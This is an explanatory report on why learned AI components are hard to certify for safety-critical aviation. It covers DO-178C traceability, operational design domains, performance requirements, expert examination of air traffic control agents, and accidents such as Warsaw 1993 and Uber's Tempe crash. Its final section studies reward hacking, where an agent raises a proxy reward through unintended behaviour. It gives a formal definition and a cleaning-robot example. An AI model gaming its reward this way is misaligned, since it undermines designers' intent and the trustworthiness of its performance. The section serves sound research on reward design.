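# Barriers to deploying learned AI systems in safety-critical operations: specification, reward design and explainability

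## How safety-critical software is approved, and what learning changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals and radiation therapy machines. In civil aviation, a regulator must approve the software in such a system before it enters service. The developer must trace every part of the program to a written requirement and show through testing that the program meets every requirement.

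A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards, and it fits the approval method for safety-critical software badly. Engineers often cannot write its requirements in full. Rewards can produce behaviour that nobody intended, people cannot see why the component reached a given output, and the data behind it are uncertain.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

Safety engineers aim to reduce risk below the level society tolerates, not to zero. The National Academies' expert committee report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), treats risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe once its risk is below that level. Air travellers tolerate very little risk. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average,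 before a fatal accident.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this idea to set numerical limits for the systems on board a large aeroplane. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The last two columns of the table below come from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

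| Effect of the failure | Tolerated probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
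| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough estimate made in the 1960s by the British authorities who certified Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, giving each failure one in a billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service. It also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable analysts calculate that failure to be, except in narrowly defined cases.

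Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, so engineers cannot estimate its failure rate as they would for a pump or a relay. Testing cannot establish a rate of one failure per billion hours either, since 95% confidence would require about three billion hours of operation without a failure. Nor can engineers test every case, because a complex system has more states than they can list. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and removing mistakes. The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous the process must be, and a level from A to E records that rigour rather than a measured failure rate.

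DO-178C sets out the process for airborne software. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces its history from the first version in 1982 to the current one, which a joint committee of the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE finished in 2011. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, its guidance consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. A companion document, DO-278A, applies much the same approach to ground systems, such as those used in air traffic control.

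### Following one requirement to its code

Take a simple invented function: a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. A high-level requirement might read: "The software shall sound the horn within half a second whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down." Designers refine it into a low-level requirement, precise enough to program from, which names the two inputs, the output and how often the check runs. A programmer then writes one line:

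`horn = (height < 500) and (not gear_locked)`

The developer records links in both directions, so an auditor can trace a high-level requirement to the low-level requirement, the line of code, the test cases and their results, or trace a line of code back to find out why it is there.

Three tests check the logic. The horn must sound at 499 feet with the gear unlocked. It must not sound at 499 feet with the gear locked, or at 501 feet with the gear unlocked. Together, the tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which is the core of modified condition/decision coverage, the measure that DO-178C requires for the most critical software.

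Suppose the program also contained a forgotten line that silences the horn in a maintenance mode. None of the three tests would run it, so a coverage tool would flag it. The developer would then have to delete the line or justify it with a requirement that safety analysts can examine. The trace therefore exposes unrequested functions as well as missing ones.

Goodloe, a NASA researcher, states the underlying idea in logical form in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Let ψ be the conditions before the program S runs and φ the required result. S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. For the horn, ψ is the condition that both sensor readings are valid, and φ is the condition that the horn is on exactly when the height is below 500 feet and the gear is unlocked. Goodloe calls a requirement that engineers can refine into this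 form an actionable specification.

Holloway and Graydon set out the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that, even for ordinary code, it relies on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. If a warning horn is required to sound at 500 feet, and that is too low for the crew to react in time, the horn will pass every test and still sound too late.

### Learning from examples and from rewards

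Nobody would train a network to sound that horn. Finding a runway in a camera image is another matter, because no programmer knows how to write rules that pick out a runway in haze, at dusk and from every angle. Supervised learning replaces the rules with examples. Engineers collect images x₁, x₂, … xₙ and attach to each a label y, the right answer. A neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, turns an image into an answer f(x, w), where w stands for its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes the weights little by little so as to reduce the average error on the examples:

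(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here L measures how far an answer is from its label. A low error on the training images means little by itself, since a network could in effect memorise them. The network has to generalise, which means giving right answers on images outside the training set. Engineers estimate how well it does this by testing the trained network on examples held back from training. The estimate holds only for conditions like those in the held-back examples, so developers have to declare the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work.

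Reinforcement learning (RL) suits tasks that require a sequence of decisions, where nobody can label each decision as right or wrong in advance. Suppose the program that learns, called the agent, has to keep aircraft apart. At each step it receives a state, such as the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, and chooses an action, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees left. The rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network, is its policy. A reward function then scores the step. It might subtract 100 points for a loss of separation and one point for every instruction, to discourage unnecessary instructions to pilots. En route, a loss of separation typically means that two aircraft are within 5 nautical miles of each other and less than 1,000 feet apart in height.

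By trial and error, almost always in a simulator, the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. The quantity it maximises, on average, is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so it determines how far ahead the agent in effect plans. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight. With γ at 0.9, it has less than 0.01%, and the agent will hardly act to avoid it.

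Designers commonly finish training an RL policy and then freeze its weights, as they do in supervised learning, although RL can also continue in operation, which is how Goodloe describes it. A frozen policy can still fail to generalise. The National Academies report that an RL policy for racing drones beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions won easily after a small change to the track.

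### Where the trace breaks

A trained network is also a program, and part of the trace from requirements to code survives. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements that specify which numbers to multiply, which to add and where to pass the result. A programmer can write code from that description, and an auditor can check the code against it. But the low-level requirements cannot be traced to the higher-level ones. No one can show that a particular group of weights implements "detect the runway in rain", because a training algorithm set all the weights together and people cannot tell from the weights what function they perform. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also places the failure here, where requirements no longer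 flow down to explicit lines of code.

Code coverage also becomes meaningless for a neural network, because the code is a few loops of arithmetic with almost no branches, and nearly all of it runs on any input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which a single randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. Any unwanted behaviour comes from the network's learned parameters, which coverage tools do not measure.

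DO-178C has a category for data files that alter what a program does, such as configuration tables, and a network's weights might fit it. The developer must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

They do find one way to approve a frozen network under the existing rules. The objectives for low-level requirements apply only from Level C upwards, so a network whose failure would have minor effects can meet the rules at Level D without the missing link. This route is useful for advisory functions, but it does not help with a component whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

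Goodloe sees the main difficulty in writing the specification. Engineers already know how to build a conventional collision avoidance system, so they can state what a learned one must do and check it against that statement. For perception they have only a large set of examples, and he asks what a specification of a hummingbird would look like. The two analyses are complementary. Engineers cannot trace requirements to weights in either a learned collision avoider or a learned runway detector. The detector is the harder case because much of the requirement is missing too, whereas testers can still recognise a wrong answer from the collision avoider.

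The obstacles to approval also make one another worse. Designers can reward only what somebody has thought to specify, so a gap in the specification becomes a gap in the reward. If nobody wrote down that controllers avoid turning the same aircraft back and forth, the reward may contain nothing to discourage it. People then ask for explanations, largely because the specification cannot settle whether an output was right. The gear horn needs no explanation because anyone can compare its behaviour with its requirement. Uncertain data worsen all three problems. Unrepresentative examples distort the specification they stand in for, an inaccurate simulator rewards manoeuvres that fail in real flight, and a faithful account of how a network reached its output is of little use if the sensor reading was false.

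### The human's role and present uses

Severity is one scale on which regulators place a learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds another, based on how much the human still does. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels, which air traffic control can illustrate:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers or analyses information without dealing directly with a user and without any link to a decision. It might sort recorded traffic data overnight.
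- **Level 1:** the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a heading that the controller may accept or ignore.
- **Level 2:** human and system share the work. The system might send the heading to the aircraft itself while the controller supervises.
- **Level 3:** the system operates with limited human intervention in real time, or none.

*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) describes the finer divisions of EASA's 2023 scheme. A person can override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. EASA did not expect Level 3 applications before 2035. A component at a low level can still cause harm, because a controller who has come to trust its suggestions may pass on a bad one. EASA therefore wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

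Present uses are at the low end of both scales. Hayes and Skogstad reported that, as of 2025, Europe and the United States limited AI in aviation to systems that are not safety-critical and allowed no learning in flight. An aircraft may record new data, but the data can be used to change the software only after further development and recertification. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an undated article by Military & Aerospace Electronics, likewise reports that AI already supports airline operations but has yet to enter flight-critical roles.

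Only a little had changed by September 2026. EASA said then that AI "is already being explored" in assistance to aircrew and controllers, flight operations support, drones, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis, and it expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne the same week (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), while the agency was still working towards requirements for each domain of aviation.

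## Incomplete specification, and what stands in for written requirements

The gear horn requirement fits into one sentence because instruments measure everything in it. Many tasks that engineers want to give to learned components cannot be specified this way. They depend on a concept with no exact definition, arise in more situations than anyone can list, or rely on skills that experts have but cannot put into words.

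Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, tried to write down what makes an object in an image a runway. They list the four-sided shape, a clear edge against the surroundings and the main painted markings as essential. A nearby control tower supports the judgement but may be missing, and the colour of the vegetation should make no difference.

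The essential features identify a runway only at close range. Suppose the camera's image is 1,024 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. An object then covers about 887 × (width ÷ distance) pixels. A runway 45 metres wide covers about 140 pixels from 280 metres away but only 7 from 6,000 metres, where a painted stripe two metres wide covers less than a third of a pixel. At that range only the shape and the edge remain visible, and a straight stretch of motorway has both. Cappi and colleagues therefore also suggest listing features that rule out a runway, such as cars or a central divider. But a car six kilometres away is also smaller than a pixel, so that list cannot settle the distant cases either.

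Listing the situations is no easier. For a camera-based landing system, they vary with wind, visibility, rain, sensor noise, the slope of the runway and obstacles beside it. Cappi and colleagues say the list could be infinite, depending on the level of detail.

Air traffic control illustrates the third difficulty. The minimum distances between aircraft are easy to write down, but instructors expect controllers to do more than keep to them. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainees learn to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing further. Whether a clearance achieves that depends on the wind, the aircraft's performance and how quickly the pilot responds. Instructors can recognise a good clearance, but Carvell and colleagues found such judgements hard to quantify.

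### Lufthansa 2904

Conventional software can also have gaps in its specification. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of the runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The official accident report, in a transcription by the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes the logic that controlled two of the aircraft's braking systems, the ground spoilers and the thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards.

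Either system could be disastrous in flight, so the software had to keep both locked until the aircraft was on the ground. No instrument measures "on the ground", so the designers expressed it through quantities that sensors could measure, namely the compression of the shock absorbers and the speed of the wheels:

`spoilers = selected and (both_struts_compressed or both_wheels_above_72_knots)`

`reversers = selected and both_struts_compressed`

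The crew had heard a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached faster than usual, as the flight manual required. They also had a tailwind, and heavy rain had left water on the runway. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, and the left nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds neither condition held, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

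The software met its requirement. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay to a touchdown too light to compress the left landing gear leg enough to count as a landing. An auditor could have traced every line of code to a requirement and found no error.

Accepting contact on one side would not always have been a safe fix. FlightGlobal reported that a Lufthansa A320's wing struck the runway at Hamburg in March 2008 as it landed in a strong crosswind. The left gear had briefly touched the ground, and the flight controls switched to ground mode although the aircraft was still technically airborne. This halved how far the pilot could move the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. The two accidents involved different functions, but in both a rule about sensor readings stood in for a concept it did not quite match. Investigators could at least read the rule and determine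 which condition had failed at which second.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle driving itself with a human operator on board struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Uber had limited testing to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour and most weather except heavy rain and snow, but had not restricted testing after dark. The vehicle was within all of these limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system had interpreted the woman.

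Its perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then used rules based on the label to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from her movement as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software restarted its prediction without using the object's earlier positions.

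| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
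| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then waited one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, and began slowing the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash.

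WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes an NTSB document saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The full report qualifies this, noting that the software could in principle have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk. Signs on the median of the road where the crash happened prohibited pedestrians from crossing, which suggests that people did cross there and that the situation was not unusual.

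The rules in Warsaw took physical measurements as input, whereas those in Tempe took a classifier's labels, so a rule about pedestrians had no effect on a pedestrian who was labelled as something else. Requirements written in terms of a classifier's output are therefore no more reliable than its labels. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That claim covers one known case and doesn't show which other kinds of crossing the designers had missed.

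### Underspecification

Training examples, like written requirements, can leave a system's behaviour unspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) trained networks repeatedly on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets, for example, a network's starting weights. The networks scored almost identically on held-out examples but performed differently on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or retinal images from a camera type absent from the training data.

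Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training examples about equally well, and the examples do not determine which setting training will reach. Two networks trained on the same examples may rely on different features of a runway and give the same output until a runway lacks one of those features. With conventional software, engineers could check the written requirement to decide which of two programs was right, but here the examples are the only requirement and both networks satisfy it.

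*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which that model is correct, and notes that two models have different scopes. A good test score for one network is therefore weak evidence about its retrained successor, even if the successor gets the same score. Developers need stress tests for each version, and to design them they must first specify the conditions the component will face.

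### Declaring the operating conditions

Engineers call the declared range of operating conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The idea comes from automated driving, where it covers conditions such as road type, weather and time of day, and EASA has adopted it for learned components in aviation. An ODD limits the circumstances in which a component has to find a runway, but it does not define what a runway is.

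Cappi and colleagues worked this out for a camera in the nose of an airliner. They described the aircraft's position relative to the runway by its distance along the approach, its angle left or right of the centreline and its angle above the ground. They described its attitude by yaw, pitch and roll. Yaw is how far the nose points to one side of the runway's direction, pitch is how far it points up or down, and roll is how far the wings tilt. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the ranges for a new version of the same open dataset of runway images.

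| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 to 5,560 m) | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Sideways angle | up to 4° either side | up to 3° either side |
| Vertical angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | up to 10° either side | up to 24°, or 18.5° within 2,500 m |
| Pitch | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
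| Roll | up to 10° either side | up to 30°, falling to 15° at 4,500 m and 10° at 2,500 m |

The two versions measure from slightly different points on the runway. The 2024 version also requires standard runway markings, a fully visible runway and only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. The last condition makes the detector's task easier, because a network that only finds runways cannot identify which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use.

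Engineers then translate the ranges into requirements on images. They use standard projection geometry to calculate where the runway's corners will appear in the image for each combination of position and attitude. The 2024 limits on pitch, for instance, keep the runway away from the very top and bottom of the image. These calculations lead to requirements on the data. The images must cover the whole approach and come from a suitable source, the labels must mark the runway's corners precisely, and the values must follow the expected distribution, a property called representativeness.

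The draft industry standard that Cappi and colleagues followed also calls for traceability in both directions between the ODD and the data. An auditor could pick a condition, such as a roll of 10 degrees at 2,000 metres, and find the images that cover it, or pick an image and find the condition it was included to cover. This restores part of the traceability lost in training, but it does not extend from the data to the model's weights.

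Such a check can expose faults. Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 synthetic training images in the first version of the dataset with its intended ODD, found that only 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside it, and removed the rest before training. Bougacha and colleagues found that the first version also included unrealistic approaches. That version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

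A runway seen from slightly outside the approach permitted by an ODD looks almost the same as one seen from just inside, so it is unclear whether a detector that reports it has made a mistake. Bougacha and colleagues created a marginal band for these cases and trained two detectors. The one trained only on runways inside the ODD still found more than half of those in the band. The one trained on both groups found about 95%, but its precision inside the ODD fell from 0.70 to 0.63 because the scoring counted reports from the band as false alarms. Developers have to decide which behaviour they want, because the ODD's ranges alone do not specify it.

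### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Setting a separate range for each parameter also leaves out the connections between them. A safe landing speed depends on the weather, so every value may be in range while the combination is unsafe or never occurs. Experts find these connections hard to write down in advance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the ODD from records of past operation.

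The method treats each recorded state (for example, height, speed and distance to another aircraft) as a point xᵢ in a space with one dimension per parameter. It removes duplicates and then proceeds as follows.

1. It surrounds every point with a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wider where recorded points lie close together and narrower around isolated ones.
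2. It combines the bells into one score for any state x: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). If three recorded points give a new state the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the others give nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73.
3. Where engineers have marked states as outside the ODD, it shrinks the bells that contribute most until the score at each of those states falls below a small limit.
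4. It sets the threshold for membership with held-out records, so that new states of the same kind will fall outside no more often than a chosen rate, such as 10%.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an experimental collision avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test states that the derived ODD accepted were inside the true one. But at the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate, it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% rate applies to states like the recorded ones, but the test also sampled large regions with no recorded states.

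Wrongly refusing a valid state is safer than accepting an invalid one, though a component that switches itself off half the time is of limited use. Simpler methods can wrongly accept invalid states. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data and drew the smallest convex shape around the rest, that shape wrongly included 55% of the test points from the missing region. Their own method included 4%, and 0.6% once they had marked the region as forbidden.

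Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If crews had often flown a risky type of approach without incident, the method would include it in the ODD, while excluding a safe approach that was rarely flown. The method can reveal combinations that experts forgot, but experts still have to judge whether the recorded ones are acceptable.

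### Whether an ODD only moves the gap

An incomplete list of parameters can do the same harm as an incomplete requirement. The Uber vehicle was within every limit its developers had declared, because those limits covered roads, speed and weather but not how people might cross. Cappi and colleagues cite an automotive standard, ISO 34503, which distinguishes the ODD from the real conditions a system may meet. Nobody can fully specify those conditions, so the list will always omit some.

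Practical convenience can also shape the list. Cappi and colleagues restricted their ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced their images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They later added a flight simulator that could. The restriction was legitimate because they declared it, but it was not based on an analysis of landing. The changes in the table above, made within two years, also suggest that the first ranges were not a settled description of an approach.

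A declared condition may be impossible to check in operation. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD, but it could not check the weather because the dataset had no weather information. To test other kinds of monitor, they added fog, blur and noise to the images and left the position data unchanged. An aircraft in fog would have passed the ODD check even though the ODD required clear weather. A network can also fail on an ordinary image well inside all the limits, and an ODD check cannot detect that failure.

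An operational design domain (ODD) does not close the specification gap, but it is still useful because it turns part of an open question about images into a list of measurable quantities. Reviewers can challenge the list, and auditors can count how many images cover each part of it. A simple program that engineers can verify by conventional means can switch the component off when a listed quantity leaves its range. The remaining danger comes from conditions that nobody listed, conditions that no sensor measures, and errors within the listed ranges. Only evidence about the component's actual performance can address those errors.

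### From a failure rate to a performance requirement

Engineers can calculate how well the component must perform even when they cannot define the object it must find. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how, using a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area of an airport. A network searches camera images for "No Entry" signs. The pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment classes a missing alert as minor and tolerates one per thousand flight hours.

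The assessment divides that allowance among the parts of the system, and the sign detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

The network does not have to recognise the sign in every image. As the aircraft approaches, it examines 12 images, and a simple rule confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses occur independently, the probability of failure is

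P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives these results:

| Misses per image | Probability of missing the sign | Against a target of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 in 10,000 | four times better |
| 12.4% | 2 in 10,000 | just meets it |
| 20% | 39 in 10,000 | about 20 times worse |

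Pai sets the requirement at no more than 10%, which leaves a margin below the limit of 12.4%. Under these assumptions, a detector that misses one image in ten is good enough for an aircraft because the system combines 12 attempts.

Developers also need enough test images to know that the measured rate is close to the true one. Pai uses a general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) independent samples, where ε is the tolerated error in the measured rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With ε at 0.012, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at one in a thousand, the bound requires 26,393 images.

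The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Twelve images taken seconds apart show nearly the same scene, so sun glare or a dirty lens that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the others. In the extreme case, the network would detect the sign in all 12 images or in none. A miss rate of 10% per image would then mean a 10% chance of missing the sign, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it.

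That distinction holds only if developers also test the target for whole taxi operations on realistic sequences of images. By the usual statistical rule, showing a rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 operations without a miss. That is a large but feasible number, whereas the three billion hours for a catastrophic failure are out of reach. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai notes that the requirements are too optimistic until they account for false detections.

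### Examining a machine as a trainee controller

Measuring a failure rate requires someone to decide what counts as a failure. Where that knowledge is tacit, as in air traffic control, developers can ask experts to judge the system's performance directly. Training colleges already assess human controllers this way, examining candidates and rejecting some even though no regulator has a complete specification of a good controller.

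Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has adapted this practice to software in a programme called Machine Basic Training. It is modelled on the first course for new NATS controllers, which lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in fictional airspace. UK regulations determine what the course must teach. Carvell and colleagues identified 39 objectives that practical exercises can assess and spent a year of workshops with controllers and instructors deciding which made sense for a machine. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and left out radio communication and human factors such as attitude and resilience.

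Developers may practise on the training exercises as often as they like but do not see the examination exercises beforehand. In the examination, the software, or agent, controls traffic for three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each competency on a four-point scale and explains the grade in writing. A separate assessor reads the reports together and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each competency. It must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor may forgive an isolated slip but not a pattern of errors.

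To measure agreement between instructors, the researchers had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by machines. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This is well above chance, but instructors can still disagree about a single run, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor. The instructors were as consistent in grading machines as in grading people.

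Two agents took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. Neither is a learned component, although learned components are also eligible. The developers revised Hawk after reading the assessors' comments, and it took the examination again in August.

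| Candidate and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

According to the assessors' comments on safety, neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. Both would have scored perfectly on a test that counted losses of separation. The assessors failed them because they had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart. They noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. If a pilot had responded slowly or the wind had changed, nothing in the instructions the agent gave would have kept the aircraft apart.

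The examination thus caught a fault that the written minimum does not cover. Hawk failed even though its rules came from experts. Interviews, training manuals and instructors' comments had not been enough to get the controllers' idea of safety into the program. Carvell and colleagues now plan to turn assessors' comments into numerical objectives and reward functions, and they will face the same difficulty in putting instructors' judgement into a formula.

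Passing the exercises would be weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. Ninety minutes of traffic is a small sample in either case, but an examiner who passes a trainee can assume much that the exercises do not test, such as that someone who handles two crossing aircraft well can also cope with a third, or will call for help if confused. Nothing justifies these assumptions for a neural network, which may fail on a slight variation of a case it has just solved. The trainee also takes further courses before receiving a licence. Hidden exercises lose some of their value when reused, because developers revise their agent after each attempt.

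The result also depends on the simulator. Carvell and colleagues compared its flight paths with those from the college's own simulators, using instructions that real trainees had given. In the worst of the three exercises, about 92% of aircraft stayed within the limits that instructors considered harmless, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. The comparison shows that the two simulators produce similar flight paths, but it does not test either against real traffic. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) begin to set out the evidence needed to trust the Bluebird simulator, including its model of real British airspace, but state that they do not yet claim to have assured it for its intended use.

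## How a reward function produces unintended behaviour

An RL agent receives only a number after each step, with no explanation of what it did wrong. Ideally, that number would come from a true reward, which scores every behaviour exactly as the designers would judge it. Nobody can write a formula for the true reward in a task like air traffic control, so designers program a proxy reward from quantities they can measure. An agent can then earn a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

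### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J(π) be the return that a policy π collects on average. A proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward function is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, and unhackable otherwise.

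One published example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because its return can rise while the true return falls. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises from 0 to 1 and the true return falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any switch that raises its return cleans at least one more of those two rooms and loses at most the kitchen, which is worth no more, so the true return cannot fall. In this example, designers can safely omit details as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they include.

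That rule fails once the robot can clean a room on some days and skip it on others. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every second day earns a true return of 1.5 points a day and a proxy return of 0.5. If it switches to cleaning the attic every day and never the kitchen, its true return falls to 1 and its proxy return rises to 1, so the second proxy is hackable too.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return, which makes the comparison empty. The proof rests on the fact that return is a weighted sum:

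J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. One can picture a policy's F as a position on a map and each reward as an even slope across it. If two slopes do not rise in exactly the same direction, some change in policy moves up one and down the other. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

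If the agent has a finite list of policies, such as twenty fixed procedures, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A neural network that outputs probabilities can vary its behaviour far more freely.

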